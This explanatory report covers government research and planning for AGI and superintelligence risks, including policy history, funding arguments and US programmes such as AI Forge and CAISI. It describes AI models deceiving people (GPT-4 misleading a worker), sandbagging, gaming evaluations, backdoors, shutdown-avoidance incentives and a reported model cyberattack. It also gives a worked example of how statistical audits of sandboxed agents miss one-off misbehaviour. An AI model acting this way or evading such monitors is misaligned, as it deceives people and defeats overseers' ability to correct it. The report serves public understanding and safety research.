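# Government research and planning for the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

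## What are governments preparing for, and why would they pay for research on it?

Governments study the dangers of AI that would match human ability, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or far exceed it, known as superintelligence. Their work includes technical research on keeping such systems under human direction, tests of existing models for early signs of trouble, and plans for what ministries and armed forces would do if the systems arrived. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense to plan for AI more advanced than any in existence, up to and including AGI (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025, in the AGORA database of AI laws).

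### The terms

AGI means AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. A single such system could draft a contract, debug a program and design a drug trial about as well as people who do those things for a living. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, uses a slightly stricter definition that covers "all or almost all" cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. A system that outdid the leading people in mathematics, law, military strategy and persuasion would qualify, but a chess program that no human can beat does not, because it only plays chess.

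Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is hard partly because developers train a model towards a mathematical objective that captures only some of what they want. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. These errors were unintended, and the models' scores on standard tests barely changed.

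A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest flagship from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In 2025, for example, several companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop a biological weapon. The companies could not rule it out, and released the models with extra safeguards.

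Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen passively, when people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back, or actively, when a system works around its overseers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) deals with the active kind, and counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter definition, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A policy specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from open sources, called the term "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, it covers a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. The Institute for Security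 and Technology, a US think tank, grades warnings from 0 to 5 instead of setting a single threshold.

### One system, several verdicts

Official definitions of AGI and superintelligence differ enough that the same system can fall into different classes depending on the definition used. One example would be a system that works unattended for weeks on broad assignments and matches a competent professional in most desk jobs, but still performs worse than the best mathematicians and trial lawyers. It could also rewrite its own code in ways that might dangerously evade oversight.

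Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would call this system "artificial superintelligence". Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Congress has not enacted, defines the term as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance across most domains, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly defeat human control. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, would not even call the system AGI. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) reserves that term for systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most people in the field mean by superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar give the least demanding definition in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence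 Act*, which requires neither autonomy nor self-modification.

| Definition | Term | What a system must do | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | artificial superintelligence | match humans across a broad range of tasks, or be able to disempower humanity | qualifies |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | artificial superintelligence | match humans in most domains, run autonomously, possibly modify itself to escape control | qualifies |
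| Bengio and colleagues | AGI | equal humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks | borderline |
| USCC | AGI | surpass the best humans at every task | does not qualify |

The definitions differ largely because the texts serve different purposes. The commissioners were recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, so they described the goal it should reach. The legislators wanted a definition that would trigger an early warning or set a limit that nobody may cross. Congress used the term "artificial general intelligence" several times in the defence act without defining it, which leaves the Pentagon to decide what it is planning for.

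### "Super Intelligence" in US documents

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It requires executive-branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers. The stated reason is that the technology has outgrown its old name. A week earlier, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

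Section 3 of the order, which the Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for exactly the technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set, which includes a film recommender.

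A federal document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore have nothing to do with superintelligence. On the day of the order, Trump also launched America.gov, a portal where people can ask about government services in plain language and, later, renew a passport. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the White House applied the new term to the portal, though it runs on two commercial chatbot models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The one-word spelling can also refer to AI in general. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the word in that sense when he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects a global scheme of control for the technology, and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* transcribed it as "superintelligence". Other uses of the label do concern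 frontier models, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary company commitments. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, but its remit can't be inferred from its name.

The order does not change statutes, earlier regulations or existing grants, and it places no duty on private parties, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president a proposed statutory definition of "Super Intelligence". No proposal had been published as of 5 December, but he may have delivered one privately, since the order does not require publication. On the day of the deadline, Trump posted that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to the Hindustan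 Times in *'Accuracy in language'*. Only Congress can change the definition in statute, so for now "Super Intelligence" still means AI of any kind.

### Why companies may do too little research

AI companies already pay for safety research. The standard argument for adding public money is that companies will fund too little of this research because safety knowledge is a public good. Many firms can use a published method without using it up, and the firm that paid for it cannot easily keep others from using it.

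Suppose a method for detecting models that hide their abilities costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five firms. A firm that pays for it alone loses $6 million, so no firm does, even though the total benefit is $20 million. If a government collects $2 million from each firm and funds the work, every firm ends up $2 million better off.

The firms could also form a club and split the cost. The club needs at least three members to be worthwhile: with three, each pays about 3.3 and comes out 0.7 ahead, whereas with two, each pays 5 and loses 1. But the two firms outside a three-member club would get the full 4 without paying, so each firm would rather stay out, and the club may never form. A government might solve this problem just by bringing the firms together. It is harder to avoid spending public money when most of the benefit goes to people outside the industry.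 If each firm gains only 1 and the rest of society gains 15, the total benefit is still 20, but the five firms together gain only 5 from a project that costs 10, so even a perfectly organised club would turn it down.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic analysis of frontier AI, concludes that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply because it has large upfront costs and its benefits spill over to rivals. However, firms have extensively refined some safety methods, which remain central to their systems. Grants are one remedy for the shortage, but a law requiring AI firms to insure one another could also push them into a joint venture on safety research.

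Competition complicates the argument. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, but drew on studies of other industries to argue that firms tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little and products gain value as more people use them. It also noted that firms have a reason to invest in safety, since a dangerous product can ruin their reputation. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a game-theoretic model with one language-model provider and several competing firms that build on its model. Competition generally led the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider might invest too little, because it did not capture the full value of its safety work. This matters for alignment because much of that work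 has to happen at the companies that train models. However, Tsoy was concerned with toxicity, misuse and misinformation, so applying the result to loss of control is an extrapolation, and the theory does not establish how much public money would be enough.

### Independence, secrets and staff

Public research can also give a government evidence that does not come from the companies it may have to regulate. Developers know what data went into a model, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues count that among the main difficulties for policymakers, who face what they call an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching bad rules and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Research can shorten the wait by producing evidence sooner.

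Governments have secret information about weapons and what their adversaries are building. Hawley and Blumenthal have proposed that the Department of Energy run classified tests, using teams of attackers as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. The Pentagon's study must assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and its report to Congress may include a classified annex.

Another reason to fund research is to have competent staff. Models improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years, and some public institutions struggle to build enough technical skill even to follow the research. A government that already employs researchers can consult them when a company reports something alarming.

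One objection to government-funded research is that the developers have the models and most of the expertise. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues put the growth in that cost at about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Companies also keep stronger systems in-house than any they sell, so public researchers may spend their grants on problems that the labs have already moved past. This is a good argument against duplicating the labs' work, but a weaker one against research that only needs access to a frontier model. Governments can pay for that access, negotiate it or compel it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require a developer to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request, or pay at least $1 million a day. The case for independent research also still holds, because outsiders would be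 checking the developers' own judgement.

### What a government can do

Governments encourage this research in several ways, some of which cost very little:

- Grants pay universities, nonprofits or companies to do the work. *Expert Survey* (2025), a US study of priorities in AI reliability and security, classed a field as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement. It recommended larger and longer commitments for important fields where progress is slow, such as supply-chain security.
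- In-house institutes such as AISI and CAISI put technical staff on the public payroll.
- Computing time, on a public supercomputer or a rented cloud, lets academics run experiments on large models that their own budgets would not cover.
- Mandated studies oblige officials to look at a question by a date. The Pentagon's committee must meet at least every three months, and the deputy secretary of defense must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.
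- Convening brings together people who would otherwise work apart. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 international report, and AISI supplied part of its secretariat.
- Conditions in law make permission to sell depend on safety work. Hawley and Blumenthal would bar a developer from releasing any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations unless it took part in federal testing.

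Funding research, planning and regulating are separate activities, though public debate often confuses them. In the case of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on tests, funding research means paying a team to find out how to detect it. Planning means deciding which officials act when a test detects it, and what powers they have. Regulating means requiring the developer to run the test, or to withhold the model if it fails. The Pentagon committee is an example of planning, because it makes policy for the department's own use of AI and places no obligation on any company. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill combines all three. It would set up a federal testing programme, ban the release of untested models, and instruct the energy secretary to draw up options, possibly including nationalisation, for preventing superintelligence.

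## How did superintelligence enter government plans?

In October 2016, the White House published its conclusion that the idea of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. Seven years later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. Academics and technology investors had brought the subject to governments' attention, but for most of those years governments wrote about it and spent little on it.

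### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Days later, on 11 January, Galef (2015) announced the resulting open letter in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Signatories of the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), included three founders of the AI company DeepMind, the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The letter recommends more research on making AI do what people want, but does not mention superintelligence.

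The accompanying research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), began with near-term matters such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. For AI that might one day outperform people at most cognitive tasks, it proposed studying how to contain an untrusted system, how a system could learn human values, how to verify a program that rewrites itself, and how to build systems that do not resist being switched off. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't finish the task once it is off.

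They compared starting early to buying home insurance, which makes sense because the chance of a fire is small but not negligible. They added that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The insurance analogy is imperfect because an insurer pays out when the house burns down, whereas research helps only if it works. Suppose losing control of an AI system would cost $10 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is $10 billion. A research programme with a 1 in 100 chance of preventing it is then worth up to $100 million, and one with a 1 in 10 chance is worth up to $1 billion. Nobody in 2015 had a good estimate of how likely such research was to succeed. But Russell and his co-authors were arguing only for a modest investment, and on these numbers even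 a poor chance of success would justify one.

Private funding followed almost immediately. On 15 January, Elon Musk, another signatory, announced a $10 million donation for research grants that the institute would administer, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

### The White House documents of 2016

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held workshops on AI in 2016, including one on safety and control, and requested public comments, receiving 161 responses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the long-term safety of AI, excerpted several of them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers work on aligning AI with its users' values before serious problems arose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed four topics that were ready for funding,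 including how to supervise a system when people can check little of its work. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, considered doomsday scenarios science fiction. Stephen Smith, responding for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but urged funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering.

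The official answer came in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch, judged that long-term worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It gave three reasons:

- General AI, its term for AGI, was at least decades away. The covering letter called it "very unlikely" within 20 years.
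- The government should adopt almost the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.
- The best way to build capacity for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The council's own evidence gave it little reason to be confident about timing. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. It also cited a review of technology forecasts, which found that predictions more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is as good a reason to distrust the council's "decades" as the survey's 2040 date.

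The council did recommend that officials watch for surprises by tracking AI milestones at home and abroad, and that companies tell the government when they expected to reach one. President Barack Obama similarly told *Wired* that there was some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon".

MIRI found the report "very promising" because it recommended research on longer-term challenges at all, but the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected to a passage likening AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he suspected that officials knew the comparison understated AI's impact and did not want to alarm the public.

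A companion document went further into the technical problem. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, a paragraph on long-term safety considered systems that might eventually make substantial changes to their own software. It proposed four lines of research:

- monitors that check whether a system still follows its designers' original goals;
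- ways to confine a system during evaluation;
- methods for inferring what users value;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

Most of this resembles the long-term agenda in a paper by Russell and colleagues, which the council cited. Within 21 months, some of the most speculative items on the open letter's agenda had reached a federal research plan. The council's advice to policymakers was compatible with its advice to researchers, since a government can change a policy faster than it can develop a mature field of science.

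The paragraph, however, came with no dedicated funding. The US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research and development in 2015, but the council gave no figure for long-term safety. It also set no research agendas for individual agencies, so every agency could follow the plan without funding any of the four lines. The council's call for more "long-term" AI research referred to work with a distant payoff, not work on distant dangers. The promised follow-up, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), dealt with jobs. The Trump administration updated the research plan in NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), after an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI.

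### China in 2017 and Britain in 2021

China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan was mainly industrial, with the aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Under the plan, officials were also to keep AI safe and controllable, study its ethics, and build the capacity to assess its safety by 2025. The plan gave priority to employment among near-term risks and to social ethics among long-term ones, and it had no passage on superintelligence. The state then funded AI, mainly to develop the technology.

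Britain was more direct about AGI. In its *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021, the UK Government wrote that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The forum post *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy, released today* highlighted another passage, in which the government put the economic and social effects of existing systems first but called it critical to take the possibility of AGI seriously. The White House had set similar priorities in 2016, but Britain also gave officials specific tasks related to AGI. The Office for AI, a small government unit, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across departments, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Central government would also work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

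Ord at Oxford and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, who study threats to humanity's future, welcomed the attention to longer-term challenges. But the commitments on long-term risk had no budget of their own. The first large sum came in April 2023, when the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

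### The summit and the order of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable GPT-4 model the following March. By September 2023, President Joe Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", and superintelligence had come up in congressional hearings and at the UN Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, described this shift but considered claims of imminent superintelligence speculative and technically disputed. It warned leaders to keep that in mind before taking steps as dramatic as creating an international agency.

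The British organisers of that autumn's summit avoided the dispute by building the agenda on "frontier AI". The official definition, quoted in Demos and GovAI (2024), covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models it covers change as the technology advances, and it requires no forecast. A UK Government paper on frontier AI argued that risks come from a model's capabilities and how people use it, so a model could be dangerous without being an AGI. The paper set out five scenarios for 2030, which officials could prepare for without agreeing on when AGI would arrive. In 2016, the danger had not seemed to need its own policy because it was expected to be several decades away.

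The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and failures to keep AI under control and aligned with human intent. The declaration does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but pledged no money in the declaration.

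But Britain had already funded an institution, turning its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now AISI. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* presented it as the first state-backed organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances. The summit also commissioned the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

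Two days before the summit, on 30 October, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of safety tests. Its definition of dangerous models included those that could evade human control through deception, a concern that the council had left to researchers seven years earlier. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidelines for testing, and the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST the same week. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the institute depended on Congress for its budget.

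Trump revoked the order and ended its reporting requirement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI that June.

### Was work on present risks the best preparation?

The council's 2016 argument still appeals to people who want to avoid choosing between present and future dangers. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* a few days before the report came out, also urged governments to address both. But the argument depends on several premises, and some have held up better than others.

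**There would be plenty of time.** The 20-year forecast runs to 2036, so it could still prove right. But progress towards general systems came much faster than the council's phrase "broad chasm" suggested. Researchers at the 2016 workshops had named three kinds of milestone on the way to AGI. The first was a single method that could do work previously requiring several. The second was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to others, such as from English–Spanish translation to writing poetry in Russian. Large language models had largely reached both by the end of 2023. The third was success at broad, unstructured tasks. The researchers' example, a robot that could do all of a person's routine housecleaning, was still out of reach.

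When the available policies were research grants and better security, it was plausible that the right policies would be the same whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. By 2023, governments were considering measures aimed at the most powerful models, such as the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. These measures had a second justification, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon is dangerous even if AGI never arrives. The later proposals to ban superintelligence make sense only if the fears are justified, so a government considering a ban has to decide whether they are.

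Some skills learned on today's AI systems carry over to much more capable ones. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible, which would do best by dumping its dirt and collecting it again. A much more capable system with a badly written goal has the same flaw, so studying the simple case helps with the harder one. Testing carries over less well. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University told a White House workshop that the most effective protection was to list possible bad outcomes and test for each. That works for a photo-captioning program, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but less well for models that can tell a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report describes such models as increasingly common.

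Existing regulators were not an obvious source of expertise either. Baum observed in 2016 that high salaries at AI companies kept experts out of government. In 2023, Britain gained expertise by setting up a new body and recruiting people from AI companies and universities.

The council relied on companies to report their progress voluntarily so that officials would see the danger coming. It also warned that competition might make companies more secretive and harder to monitor. In March 2023, OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, citing competition and safety. Biden's order legally required companies to report, but the requirement lasted less than 15 months.

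Defenders of the argument can fairly point out that it also depended on the government investing in long-term research at the same time. The 2016 documents did not secure that investment. The council was right that much of the early work would be useful in any case, but the plan left the government poorly prepared for rapid progress.

### Who was speaking by the end of 2023

In 2015, the people raising the subject were mostly academics, company researchers and a few wealthy donors. By the end of 2023, they included heads of government and the chief executives of the companies building the technology. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, who had signed the 2015 letter, publicly rejected such fears.

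The evidence had also changed. Russell and his co-authors had relied on theory and historical analogies, and the White House on expert surveys. In 2023 there were also tests of working models. In a test before its release, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get him to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. The researchers had set up the task and helped the model, and they found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own. The test showed that a model could deceive someone in pursuit of a goal, but not that it could escape human control.

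In 2016, the White House relied on an interagency subcommittee to follow progress in AI. At the end of 2023, Britain had an institute with staff and a budget, while Congress had not yet funded the US institute.

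## What research has the United States government funded?

Congress has given the US institute, now CAISI, about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. The federal government also funds AI safety research through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which makes grants to universities, and through DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence services. Most of these programmes concern the AI models of their time, not explicitly AGI or superintelligence. In 2026, though, DARPA and NSF began asking universities to work on problems that get worse as AI improves, such as how to check an AI system's work when it is beyond the checkers' own knowledge.

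### Grants from the National Science Foundation

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for a grant programme of the same name, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF wanted systems that withstand extreme events, and monitoring that detects anomalous or unsafe behaviour. For instance, a self-driving car that has never encountered a flooded road should detect the unusual conditions and slow down.

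The forum post *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* reported that the programme was worth $20 million and followed a year of negotiation. NSF's partners were the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF and classified it under potential risks from advanced AI, whereas NSF justified the programme by the rapid growth of AI systems and their use in high-stakes settings. A donor worried about future AI and an agency concerned with current systems could therefore fund the same research.

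NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, which ExecutiveGov reported were for 11 projects. One project used distributional reinforcement learning, in which a system learns the whole range of results an action might have, not just the average. This lets it distinguish between two manoeuvres that have the same average score when only one carries a small chance of a crash.

NSF has since archived the call. Applications closed a year before Trump returned to office, so the change of administration did not close the programme. NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource, a pilot that began in 2024 and gives researchers and students computing power, data and tools for AI research in general.

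The president proposed cutting NSF's budget by nearly 55% for fiscal 2027, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). A House bill would cut it by 20%, to $7.0 billion.

### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told DARPA to lead a research programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. DARPA and NSF responded with a programme called AI Forge. The White House also recommended giving the three subjects priority in the next federal research plan and holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems.

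Interpretability research tries to make a model's behaviour and its causes understandable to people. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", a definition close to that of alignment. Safety researchers often use "control" more narrowly, for safeguards that would hold even if the model were working against them.

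DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that military and intelligence work needs unusually reliable AI, and that companies neglect the necessary research because it has no immediate commercial payoff. Eight frontier AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the research questions at a workshop in January 2026. The companies' involvement makes them more likely to use the results, but it may also steer the programme away from questions they don't want investigated.

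Several of DARPA's first questions come from the alignment literature. One concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns something that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, a drone trained only on landing pads next to hangars might learn to land next to hangars. Another question concerns agents that recognise a test and game it. DARPA also wants sandboxes, or sealed environments, designed on the assumption that the agent inside may not be trustworthy.

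Checking every action an agent takes in a sandbox is too slow. If an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take 84 people. DARPA suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing the rest statistically. If 1% of actions need approval and reviewers sample 1% of the others, two people can manage the resulting 199 checks an hour. But if ten of the actions that don't need approval are harmful each hour, the audit has only about a 10% chance of catching at least one within an hour, and about 90% within a day. Statistical auditing is therefore better at catching an agent that misbehaves repeatedly than one that needs to misbehave only once.

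Through its AI Forge programme, DARPA offered $750,000 to $3 million or more per project for university-led work lasting up to a year, with several awards annually. Each university had to submit a single response approved by a senior official, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a notice on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* programme page.

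Research has been slower to start. In late August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first application cycle had already closed. On 25 November, the programme's website still gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists the questions for the second cycle, which are closer to the concerns about AGI. They include how to control AI systems that carry out research and development autonomously, and how to verify the scientific output of systems that "exceed human expertise". The first guide raised a similar problem under interpretability, and proposed using AI to help evaluate AI, along with ways to test whether the evaluators are reliable.

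### Earlier work at DARPA and IARPA

DARPA ran other programmes in this area before AI Forge. Its Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021, and its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme funded defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Both began before ChatGPT and dealt mostly with narrower systems, such as image classifiers.

IARPA's TrojAI programme funded research on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model during training. For example, a model might read every road sign correctly except a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. This research is also relevant to much more capable AI, because a model that behaves well until some rare condition arises is dangerous whether someone planted the behaviour or it emerged by accident.

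IARPA also works with a NIST task group on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and security weaknesses in generative AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the work is meant to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis, so it concerns present models.

### CAISI

CAISI, which was renamed after Trump's September order, spends much of its effort on testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and examines foreign models for backdoors. Besides testing American companies' models, it has to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation.

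The remit directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testers can demonstrate these on an existing model, but not how a future system would escape control. That distinction became less clear in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Jay Obernolte called the incident a "loss of control" at a House hearing, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

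Much of CAISI's published research concerns specific dangers from current models:

- With AISI, it tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results.
- With the company Scale AI, it developed a test of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried it on roughly 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.
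- Its research blog has covered cheating on evaluations of AI agents. This matters more for loss of control, because a model that can pass a test without doing the task may also pass a safety test without being safe.

CAISI gained access to more models in 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

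The centre's leadership has been less stable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime, and he was still doing so in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, though others thought the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

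The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That was too broad or soon out of date, because NIST lists guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Both use the new terminology, so they appeared after the September order. But both are about methods, and neither explains why the centre stopped releasing its findings on particular models, a question Congress asked in August.

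Ten million dollars would pay for only 40 employees for a year if each cost $250,000 including overheads, with nothing left for computing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that CAISI needed more resources, partly because the experts it wants can easily earn more at companies. He hoped to recruit them for temporary positions.

The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory budget by about $115 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when that fiscal year began on 1 October, so the increase was still only a request at that point.

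### The bill to put CAISI into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it. Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 18 June 2026. The bill would establish the centre by statute to maintain American leadership in the "research, development, and evaluation" of AI, and would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

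The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The annual sum is $8 million less than the president requested for 2027. Obernolte himself called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher still. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

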